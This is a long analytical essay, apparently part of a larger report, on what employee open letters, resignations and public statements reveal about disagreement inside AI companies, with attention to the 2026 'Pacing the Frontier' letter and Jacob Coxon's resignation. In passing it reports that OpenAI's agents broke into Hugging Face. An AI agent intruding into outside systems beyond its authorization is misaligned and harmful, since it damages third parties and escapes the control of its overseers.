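If the laboratory then fires a critic and each objector's chance of speaking falls to 1 percent, the probability that nobody speaks is about 95 percent with 5 objectors and 67 percent with 40. The same month of silence now raises the reader's estimate of the probability that there are 5 objectors, rather than 40, from 50 percent to only 59. The silence has lost most of its value as evidence, even though nobody has changed their mind about the position.

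When speaking publicly is this risky, each person who does so is a sign that more objectors are staying silent. A reader would expect about one public critic among 20 objectors if 5 percent of objectors speak publicly, and one among 100 if 1 percent do.

Real employees do not decide independently, so the effect of a dismissal is harder to predict. In the earlier chain of ten researchers, if the laboratory fires the first objector before the second speaks, the other nine may stay quiet. But a dismissal can also provoke people who would otherwise have said nothing, as Gebru's departure did at Google.

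The effect of Wang's dismissal on other OpenAI staff also depends on why they think she lost her job. If they are convinced that it was only because of an executive's email, those who never see executives' email have little reason to become more cautious about criticizing the company, but if they suspect that the email was an excuse, they have good reason to be more cautious. Outsiders don't know which explanation most of the staff believe, so they can't tell how much weaker silence at OpenAI has been since October as evidence that staff agree with the company.

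## Open letters signed by employees

Employees who would not criticize their company alone may do it alongside several hundred colleagues, especially if they can sign anonymously. Open letters also provide a count of people, which is rare in evidence about internal disagreement. The count can't be treated as a poll, because nobody asked the people who didn't sign what they thought.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

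On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A week later, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of a few sentences, appeared online with more than a thousand signatures from employees of AI companies. The signatories warn of "a real risk" that automated AI research will speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they add that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules that the world would need "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

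The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped the employees organize the statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. At least one employer therefore influenced what its employees signed.

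*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the list, saved on the first day. It had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the other 18 worked at smaller laboratories or at companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Seventy signers had added a public comment. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison, so most of those people had signed by the end of the first day.

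### From signatures to opinions

That evening the researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signers at three companies with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reprints the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The last two columns, added here, show how many staff would have agreed with the letter if half, or only a fifth, of those who agreed had signed it.

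| | Signers | LinkedIn headcount | Share who signed | Share who agreed, if half of them signed | Share who agreed, if a fifth of them signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 20% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 7% | 17% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 4% | 10% |

The headcounts are rough because LinkedIn can include contractors and former employees who haven't updated their profiles, and it misses anyone without a profile. In February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) estimated that OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees, though the company may have grown since. If the true figure in July was 8,000, 4.4 percent of OpenAI's staff had signed.

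The Google figure has a worse problem, because Mowshowitz uses Google DeepMind's headcount, but the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security chief at Google Cloud. The 199 signers are about 0.1 percent of the nearly 200,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The right denominator is probably between the two headcounts, since the organizers sought people who work on advanced AI, but nobody has published it.

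Exact headcounts would not remove the larger uncertainty in the last two columns, because nobody knows what share of the letter's supporters signed it. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, so support there could have been anywhere from about 10 percent, if every supporter signed, to nearly 100 percent, if only one in ten did.

Signature rates are also an unreliable way to compare agreement between companies. Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, which could mean that three times the share of staff agreed, or that those who agreed were more likely to sign. For example, if 20 percent agreed at each company, the same gap would appear if half of them signed at Anthropic and one in six at OpenAI. Anthropic is the smaller company, so news of a letter may spread faster there.

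### When the boss has signed too

Besides Amodei and Pachocki, four other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief research officer signed the letter. Both companies officially endorsed it the same day, and Anthropic noted in its endorsement that its chief executive had signed.

Employees at either company could therefore sign with little fear of punishment, which should have raised the share of supporters who signed. If so, the table's 20 percent is a better estimate for Anthropic than its 49 percent. Endorsement can also lead people to sign without really agreeing. Suppose half of the supporters at Anthropic signed, along with 2 percent of other employees, perhaps because their manager or the rest of their team was signing. With the same 9.8 percent of staff signing, about 16 percent would have agreed.

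This pressure seems to have been mild. About nine in ten people at Anthropic had not signed by the evening of the first day, which would be strange if colleagues expected them to. Almost a quarter of all the signatures (267) were anonymous. Somebody who signs to impress a manager has no reason to withhold their name, so those signatures are probably sincere. Some anonymous signers may have worried about online harassment from strangers or about a future employer.

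Because Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, their employees who signed were supporting their company's position, and even a very high count would not have exposed a dispute with management. Employees who thought the letter was alarmist or too weak had no way to record that view on it. The signers include people who later fell out badly with their employers. Jacob Coxon signed while still at Anthropic. Jasmine Wang and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, both signed about two months before OpenAI fired Wang.

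The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects objections from critics, including one from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." That is a fair reason to discount Amodei's signature, because a chief executive can do much more than sign a letter, but not the signature of a junior engineer, who can't stop anything. Amodei's answer is in the letter, which is based on the assumption that a company slowing down alone would mostly hand the lead to others. Sinofsky's objection works only against someone who doesn't accept that assumption.

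### Why people who disagree could all sign

The letter is a coalition text. The signers' own comments show how widely their reasons differed.

| Signer | Comment, in brief |
|---|---|
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | The world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must coordinate to slow it down in order to survive |
| Dean Ball, OpenAI | It is unclear whether or when slowing down will be necessary, but having no plan for how to do it would be negligent |
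| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI | It is unclear what form the tools should take, and they should not be "expansive or excessive" |
| Danny Sawyer, Google | Pacing will be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but a planned attempt would be better than a sudden one in a crisis |
| John Schulman, Thinking Machines | The letter helps everyone learn that coordination may be needed, and laboratories should start designing it before the government steps in |

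Gao and Sawyer work on the same technology and endorsed the same request, but one thinks people must slow AI down to survive and the other fears that trying to could make things worse. They might well have voted differently on an actual slowdown.

The other comments on akrolsmir's copy show wide disagreement within laboratories. At Anthropic, Jeremy Hadfield did not think the pace of development was dangerous yet, while Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called building machines smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, "an insane and suicidal thing to do." At OpenAI, Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead, but an anonymous colleague wanted an effort not tied to any one country. Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a negotiated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Joseph Krisciunas, also at OpenAI, called his own endorsement "conflicted" because he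 distrusts governments with technology this powerful.

These comments come from only 6 percent of the signers, and people with something unusual to add may have been more likely to write one, so they can't be used to estimate how many signers agreed with Gao and how many with Sawyer. They are enough to show that the total number of signers can't be counted as support for either view.

Two outsiders described the signers' views in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, speaks of "such strong consensus" across rival companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, says "they don't want a pause." Johnston is right about the request, at least among those who signed. Wildeford may be right about the people he talked to, but David Clyde, who works on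 pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, thought there was nothing to lose from slowing down collectively.

### The argument over the wording

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the letter clause by clause, and Mowshowitz answered him. Both think AI could kill everyone, and both were glad the letter existed, but they disagreed about how much plain speaking the organizers should have given up to get more signatures.

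Soares disliked the opening, which calls a dramatically better future possible but "not guaranteed." He thought this was an odd way to describe a dispute between experts who put the chance of destroying civilization at 2 to 20 percent and experts who put it above 90. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, somebody would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was the weakest sentence in the letter. They differed over the phrase "To realize AI's potential," which Soares rejected outright because it assumes that AI is a good thing that needs a little care. Mowshowitz thought that objection was too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside."

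Soares's most useful criticism concerns the phrase "address emerging risks." He suspected that readers would take it to mean problems like the Hugging Face break-in, while many signers would privately mean machines that escape human control and replace humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose," and that this was the right choice. Both men therefore agree that readers can't tell from the wording how much danger each signer sees, which matters most to anyone trying to learn what employees believe. The ambiguity probably attracted more signers.

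They also disagreed about the remedies. Soares saw little use in "security measures" and "oversight" once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. Mowshowitz thought they would help somewhat and that the letter had not presented them as sufficient. Soares read the reference to "work already underway" as companies pretending to have things under control. Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House, which is more likely to extend an existing policy than to adopt a new one.

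Soares proposed replacing the middle of the letter with a request for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control." Mowshowitz strongly preferred this version but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signers. He is probably right, given comments like Sawyer's. It would be useful to know how many, and the organizers could have found out by offering two versions. Because they offered only the milder text, the total combines employees who wanted to stop with those who wanted a committee to study the matter.

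### Meta's chief scientist and chief executive

Signatures from Meta employees are harder to explain as attempts to please the boss, because the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued nearly the opposite that same week. The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz* (2026) lists an open letter, an opinion article in the *Wall Street Journal* and an interview with the *New York Times*. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reported on the opinion article on the afternoon of July 28, the day *Pacing the Frontier* came out. In the opinion article, Zuckerberg asked whether superintelligence would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or a tool that empowers everyone. The Next Web adds that he described other laboratories' talk about AI as "overwhelmingly filled with doom."

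Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* that day, as did Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research, and Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk. Zhao wrote that AI was progressing at a rate society might not be ready for and would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks." Readers of Zuckerberg's article alone would not have guessed that Zhao held this view.

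The disagreement may still be smaller than it looks. Zuckerberg was arguing about who should control AI, while the letter is about how fast it should develop, and a person can worry about both. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines signed although he thinks many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands, which is close to Zuckerberg's complaint. Song called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be needed. Knapp (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*, quotes Zuckerberg's view that no single superintelligence could be aligned with everyone, and the three Meta executives did not contradict that view by signing.

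But Zuckerberg did not adopt the letter's position either. Yank-Jacobs (2026) notes in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that he was conspicuously absent when Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for pacing in September. The 62 signatories from Meta were a tiny part of a company with tens of thousands of employees, most of whom do not build advanced AI. Still, each of them took a position, publicly or anonymously, that their chief executive had declined to take, so a signature from Meta is better evidence of internal disagreement than one from Anthropic.

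### The letter for California's SB 1047

Some letters have put employees more directly at odds with their companies. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and would have let the state sue them over severe harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After obtaining amendments, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

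On September 9, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote in their personal capacities that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as making biological weapons easier to obtain. Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of the month.

OpenAI employees who signed were publicly contradicting their company on a specific bill, three weeks before the governor's deadline for deciding on it, which is stronger evidence of disagreement than a signature on *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employees who signed were roughly in line with their company's letter, though more enthusiastic. Signatures from people who had already left are not evidence of what current staff thought. The headline figure combines all three groups. It proves that opposition to the bill within OpenAI was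 not unanimous, which was unlikely anyway, but gives almost no idea of how many people there supported it.

### The letters on military use

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models in classified work for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of people in the United States, and weapons that select and kill people without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" unless it agreed. When it didn't, the Pentagon applied the label and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged this in court.

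During that dispute, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided," which asked their leaders to stand with Anthropic. Later, while Google was negotiating its own agreement with the Pentagon, employees wrote to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the signers as "deeply concerned" about the negotiations. The number of signatures on both letters grew quickly.

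| Date in 2026 | Letter | Reported signers |
|---|---|---|
| February 26 | "We Will Not Be Divided" | More than 160 from Google and 40 from OpenAI |
| About February 27 | "We Will Not Be Divided" | More than 450, almost 400 of them from Google |
| After the Pentagon applied its label | "We Will Not Be Divided" | Almost 1,000 |
| April 27 | Google staff to Pichai | More than 600 |
| May 4 | Google staff to Pichai | Around 1,000 |

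The first count comes from Axios, the second from Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, and the third from TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The April figure comes from AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The May figure comes from a single anonymous Google DeepMind researcher, who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The two letters' totals can't be added together because many Google employees may have signed both.

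An early signature count mostly measures how far a letter has spread. The February letter had about 200 signatures on the 26th and nearly five times as many later. Hundreds of people are unlikely to have changed their minds about autonomous weapons in between. More of them had heard about the letter by then, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic.

The February letter did not clearly contradict the companies when people signed it, because it asked leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands, which they seemed to be doing already. On February 27 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports that more than 100 AI employees at Google sent chief scientist Jeff Dean a separate letter asking for such limits, and that Dean had himself voiced support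 for Anthropic's position.

OpenAI then signed a contract that allowed all lawful uses. After a backlash from customers and staff, Altman apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The signers had backed OpenAI's stated position in February, but the contract put them at odds with its conduct, so the date of a signature matters as much as the name.

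The letter to Pichai opposed management more plainly, and it failed. Google made its agreement and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. In 2018, after thousands of employees signed a protest against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, Google let that contract lapse. Only about one thousand signed the letter to Pichai, but other factors would have lowered the number even if employees' views on military work had stayed the same. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power. The DeepMind researcher said some colleagues didn't know the letter existed.

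Letters signed by Google employees also show that a small number of signatures proves little. On its first day, 191 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which no Google executive is known to have opposed and a few had signed. Almost 400 signed "We Will Not Be Divided" within about two days, and around 1,000 eventually signed the letter to Pichai. The letter to Pichai was surely the riskiest to sign, yet its count is the highest of the three. Employees may care more about a contract their employer is about to sign than about a request to the government for future tools, or the organizers may have reached more of the company.

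The share of signers who withhold their names is one sign of how risky they think signing is. About half the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" had withheld their names when Engadget counted, compared with 24 percent for *Pacing the Frontier*. Six of the thirteen signers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter did the same. In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter attacking their company's AI plans, all without giving their names (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI*). Organizers have different rules about names, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the expectation that employees withhold their names more often when a letter opposes management.

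### When almost everybody signs

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, citing OpenAI in November 2023, when the board had just removed Altman. On November 20, about 500 employees published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and Greg Brockman and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. By that evening, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed. Within two days, Altman and OpenAI agreed on his return.

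More than 90 percent of the staff signed the letter, so few supporters can have stayed silent, but it is hard to tell how many of the signers were reluctant. Employees had a financial reason to sign. They had been expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive if Altman stayed away. *Business Insider* reported in December 2023 that some staff had felt pressured to sign, that longtime employees with a lot of money at stake had phoned colleagues late at night, and that hardly anyone wanted to work for Microsoft. Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said in 2024 that staff had heard only two options, his immediate return or the destruction of the company, and that many were afraid of retaliation.

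Toner was on the losing side of the dispute and *Business Insider*'s sources were anonymous, so neither account is conclusive. Many employees clearly did want Altman back, and some had said so publicly before the letter appeared. Hundreds of people also signed within hours, in the middle of the night, which looks more like enthusiasm than the result of sustained pressure. But people can be eager to protect their company and their own finances without having much of an opinion about the chief executive.

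A list of signatures could hide a lot of reluctance. As a hypothetical example, suppose two-thirds of the staff sincerely wanted Altman back, and 98 percent of them signed, along with 80 percent of everyone else. The letter would then have signatures from 92 percent of the staff, and the company would look almost unanimous even though a third of its employees were unconvinced.

The order of signing matters too. The first people to sign were threatening directors who still controlled the company, while those who signed on Monday afternoon were joining a large majority that seemed to be winning. By then, not signing was more conspicuous than signing. This is a fast version of Kuran's chain of cautious researchers, and it could have led people to sign who would never have gone first. The few dozen who held out might be more informative than the 700 who signed, although some of them were presumably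 just traveling or asleep.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, voted on the Friday to remove Altman. By Monday he had signed a letter calling on the whole board, himself included, to resign, and had posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. His signature did not reflect how he had voted three days earlier.

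## Resignations and public disagreement by serving staff

Sutskever left OpenAI six months later, in May 2024. In his farewell post he wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI, and he did not mention his vote to remove Altman. People usually give up more by resigning than by signing a statement, but outsiders learn little from a resignation unless the person explains it candidly. Jacob Coxon explained his resignation from Anthropic, and several colleagues who were staying answered him publicly. Their exchange is the best available case for comparing a company's position with what its staff say under their own names.

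### Coxon's charges

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation in a series of posts on X on September 8, 2026. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. He had done this for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he changed companies partly because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously.

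Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, but he criticized them for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves," which he called "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack."

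Coxon thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American laboratories more likely, but he doubted that such agreements would prevent a global race. He wrote that stopping one might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities." He asked other researchers to use the moment to call for different conditions.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express more fear in private. If he is right, readers who rely on public statements will underestimate how worried the leaders of these companies are.

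In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His main criticism of Anthropic is therefore a prediction about how competition will affect it, which outsiders can judge almost as well as he can.

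Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up shares in a company about to go public is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that his colleagues agreed with him. In four months in one part of a company with thousands of employees, he would have met only a small fraction of them. He also still owned OpenAI equity, though he had criticized OpenAI just as severely.

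### How Anthropic's staff and leaders replied

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to reliably pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he added that Anthropic was making an honest effort but had so far found no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. Headlines mostly left out that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about much more capable successors that AI systems would help to build (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

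Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that companies continue despite the danger because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get ahead. He thinks researchers can nudge AI systems toward better behavior but have no way to robustly align them. He wrote that the plan, "insofar as there is a plan," is to make AI systems good enough at alignment research to align their own successors. He also wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down," and that this had been the purpose of *Pacing the Frontier*, which he had signed.

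A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026).

The company's own reply was milder, with a spokesperson telling City AM that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been transparent that AI would bring enormous benefits and unprecedented risks. They added that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models.

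Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei as telling CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Coxon's posts may not have forced the chief executive to act, because the essay contained a detailed plan that probably took more than four days to prepare. Nolan also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had published a post in favor of slowing down two days before Coxon resigned.

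### What contradicted the company and what repeated it

The table compares the main claims with what Anthropic and its chief executive had published by the end of that week.

| Claim | Made by | Compared with Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks | Repeats it |
| The chance is above 10 percent within a decade | Hubinger | The company gives no figure, but Amodei's own estimate of 10 to 25 percent is similar |
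| There is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger | Blunter than the safety framework, which declines to guarantee that such AI would be safe |
| Commercial incentives are one reason companies keep going | Marks | Amodei agrees that they can drive a race, but writes that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit" |
| Leaders are more afraid in private than they sound in public | Coxon | Contradicts the claim to have always been transparent |
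| Anthropic is not acting responsibly | Coxon | Contradicts it |
| A temporary ban on improving models may be necessary | Coxon | Contradicts Amodei, who writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training" |

Neither of the two serving employees flatly contradicted the company. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is the most awkward for Anthropic, because a customer or investor who had read only about strong safeguards would have been more optimistic. But the two statements are compatible, since the spokesperson was mostly describing today's models, where Hubinger also thought the risk was low, and Hubinger was mostly describing superintelligence.

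Coxon's disagreement with Amodei is mainly about strategy. Stanciuc reads the case in much the same way, as a trap where everyone involved seems to believe the risk is real but nobody believes they can stop alone. paddo thinks the real question is "who gets to hold the wheel." That fairly describes Coxon's complaint about a private company's Slack, though Amodei partly concedes the point. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have employee-like access to AI companies, asks governments to help coordinate the pace, and writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. He also writes that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all," which leaves open not pursuing it. Unlike Coxon, he would still have Anthropic keep training models while governments negotiate.

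paddo also wrote that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing." That was reasonable on September 13, when the essay was only a day old, but looks too harsh since Anthropic delayed training its next model in November.

Coxon's claim about private fear is harder to check. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI, which supports the claim for the industry in general. Amodei has already given an estimate of 25 percent in public, so the gap between his public and private views can't be very large unless his private estimate is well above that.

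Marks's most surprising remark was that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, people who read executives' essays and assume that the staff feel the same will overestimate how worried the staff are. People usually suspect the opposite, that the staff are more alarmed than a calm official position suggests. Senior people may be more worried because they have seen more, or they may just feel safer saying so. They may also have joined when the company was small and attracted mostly people who were already worried about AI, whereas a recent hire may have come for the salary or the engineering.

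Marks gave no figures and was generalizing about AI developers as a whole. He leads a safety team, so the senior people he knows best may be unusually worried. Meta looks like an exception, since its chief scientist sounded far more worried in July than Zuckerberg did.

According to paddo, Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal hidden views after others have done so. The speed of the replies fits Kuran's model. However, Marks had already signed a public letter, and the chief executive had talked about extinction for years, so a senior safety researcher at Anthropic risked little by agreeing that the danger was real. Agreeing that Anthropic was not acting responsibly would have taken more courage, and neither Hubinger nor Marks wrote that. Benton's phrase "broadly accurate" might include that criticism, but it is too vague to count as agreement.

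Coxon's first post drew 169 million views within five days, according to paddo, but this number also does not measure support inside the laboratories. Lichtenberg thinks much of the attention came from public anger about data centers, and points out that chain reactions of this kind can make people appear to agree far more than they do.

### Earlier resignations

Anthropic was founded because of a disagreement inside OpenAI that OpenAI's announcement did not mention. In December 2020, OpenAI wrote that Dario Amodei was leaving after nearly five years, that he and a handful of colleagues planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and that it supported the move. Amodei later explained in interviews that his group had believed safety work had to accompany making models larger, and that leaving to pursue one's own vision was more productive than arguing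 with somebody else's. For some time after the announcement, which was not false, an outsider would reasonably have thought the group had left because of its research interests.

Jan Leike was much more direct. He and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, within hours of Sutskever. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time," that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

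Leike's complaint about computing power is more useful to outsiders than most resignation statements because it concerns a company promise that others could check. *Fortune* reported soon afterward, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to its 20 percent. Altman largely agreed with Leike, as Amodei later would with Coxon, and wrote that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. For months before that, readers of OpenAI's announcements would have believed the company had made this research a priority, while the person in charge of it believed it had not.

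Other people who left raised objections that were less specific to their employer. In January 2025, safety researcher Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years there. He called the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble" and wrote that no lab had a solution to alignment. He added that labs that cut corners could push others to speed up, even those that wanted to develop AGI responsibly. Nearly all of this could have appeared in Amodei's September 2026 essay.

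Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril." Inshorts' *Anthropic's safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns, warns of 'world in peril'* quotes the next sentence, in which Sharma attributes the peril to a series of interconnected crises as well as AI and bioweapons. Sharma also wrote that people at Anthropic constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most, but described no decision in which they had given in to it. Journalists often list this letter with Leike's, although it doesn't identify any company policy that Sharma opposed.

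The clearest resignation over military work came the following month, when Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, left about a week after the company signed its contract with the Pentagon. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security, but wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorization were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got." She later said her concern was mainly about governance, because OpenAI had announced the deal before defining the limits. She also expressed respect for Altman and the team. A headline such as "OpenAI robotics chief quits over Pentagon deal" is accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that she opposed all military AI.

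These statements have little in common except that each came from someone who left. Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities, Adler to a race that included every company, and Kalinowski to the way executives had made one decision. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI over its handling of economic research. A count of "safety resignations" that included all four would not measure any particular disagreement.

### People who objected and stayed

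A few employees have criticized their company in public and kept their jobs. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the nonprofit Encode, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company, which was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, demanded Calvin's private messages about California's SB 53, which Encode had supported, among other things. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had intervened in the lawsuit on Musk's side and that the company wanted to know who was funding the nonprofit. Encode denied taking money from Musk.

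Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's account the same day. He wrote that this didn't seem great, and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career." He added that OpenAI should not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one," and that he wouldn't work there if he doubted its sincere commitment to doing good.

OpenAI did not fire Achiam. It disbanded the mission alignment team in February 2026 and made him its chief futurist, and he still worked there in July, when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Nobody has shown that the change of job was connected to the post he wrote four months earlier. The post is still informative, because it shows that a senior employee whose role was to explain the company's mission thought one mild sentence might end his career. A junior engineer reading it might well have decided to say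 nothing.

Achiam's objection was also narrow. He criticized a legal tactic and defended the organization in the same post, which is close to Hirschman's picture of a loyal member who speaks up instead of leaving. Outsiders could learn from the post that at least one senior employee disliked the subpoenas, but they would have been wrong to conclude that he opposed OpenAI's position on regulation.

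Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, also objected to the Pentagon contract but didn't resign. He posted that he personally didn't think the deal was worth it. Lists of resignations include Kalinowski but not McLaughlin, although both disliked the decision.

Anthropic's staff had an equally good occasion to object in February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally. Since 2023, its safety framework had required it to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors pushed ahead wouldn't help anyone. According to the new framework, if the most careful developers paused and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do frontier research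 and influence policy.

The most detailed staff comment, a post by Karnofsky, supported the change. He wrote that he had pushed for it for about a year and thought some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. But he had led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his post is weak evidence of what an ordinary employee thought.

Hubinger had defended the original policy in October 2023 in a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that such a policy was a better route to a pause than a general call for one, because it named the conditions under which a company would stop and what it would have to do to resume. Anthropic later gave up much of what he had praised. His reply to Coxon mentioned the missing plan for superintelligence but not the missing pause, and Kaplan's argument may have persuaded him in the meantime, so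 the reply may not have been a delayed protest against that decision. In September City AM still described the framework as setting out when to slow development, so the change was evidently easy to miss.

Sharma resigned about two weeks before the new policy. The resignation letter didn't mention the policy, and the timing is poor evidence that Sharma left because of it, though people have connected the two. If many people at Anthropic objected to dropping the commitment, they didn't say so publicly.

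### Who leaves, and who explains why

Suppose an organization has 100 staff, of whom 30 disagree with its position. Fifteen of the dissenters resign. The share of dissenters among those who remain is

(30 − 15) / (100 − 15) = 15 / 85 ≈ 18 percent.

As in the earlier example of the 400-person laboratory, honest surveys before and after the departures would appear to show that the leaders had won people over, even though nobody had changed their mind.

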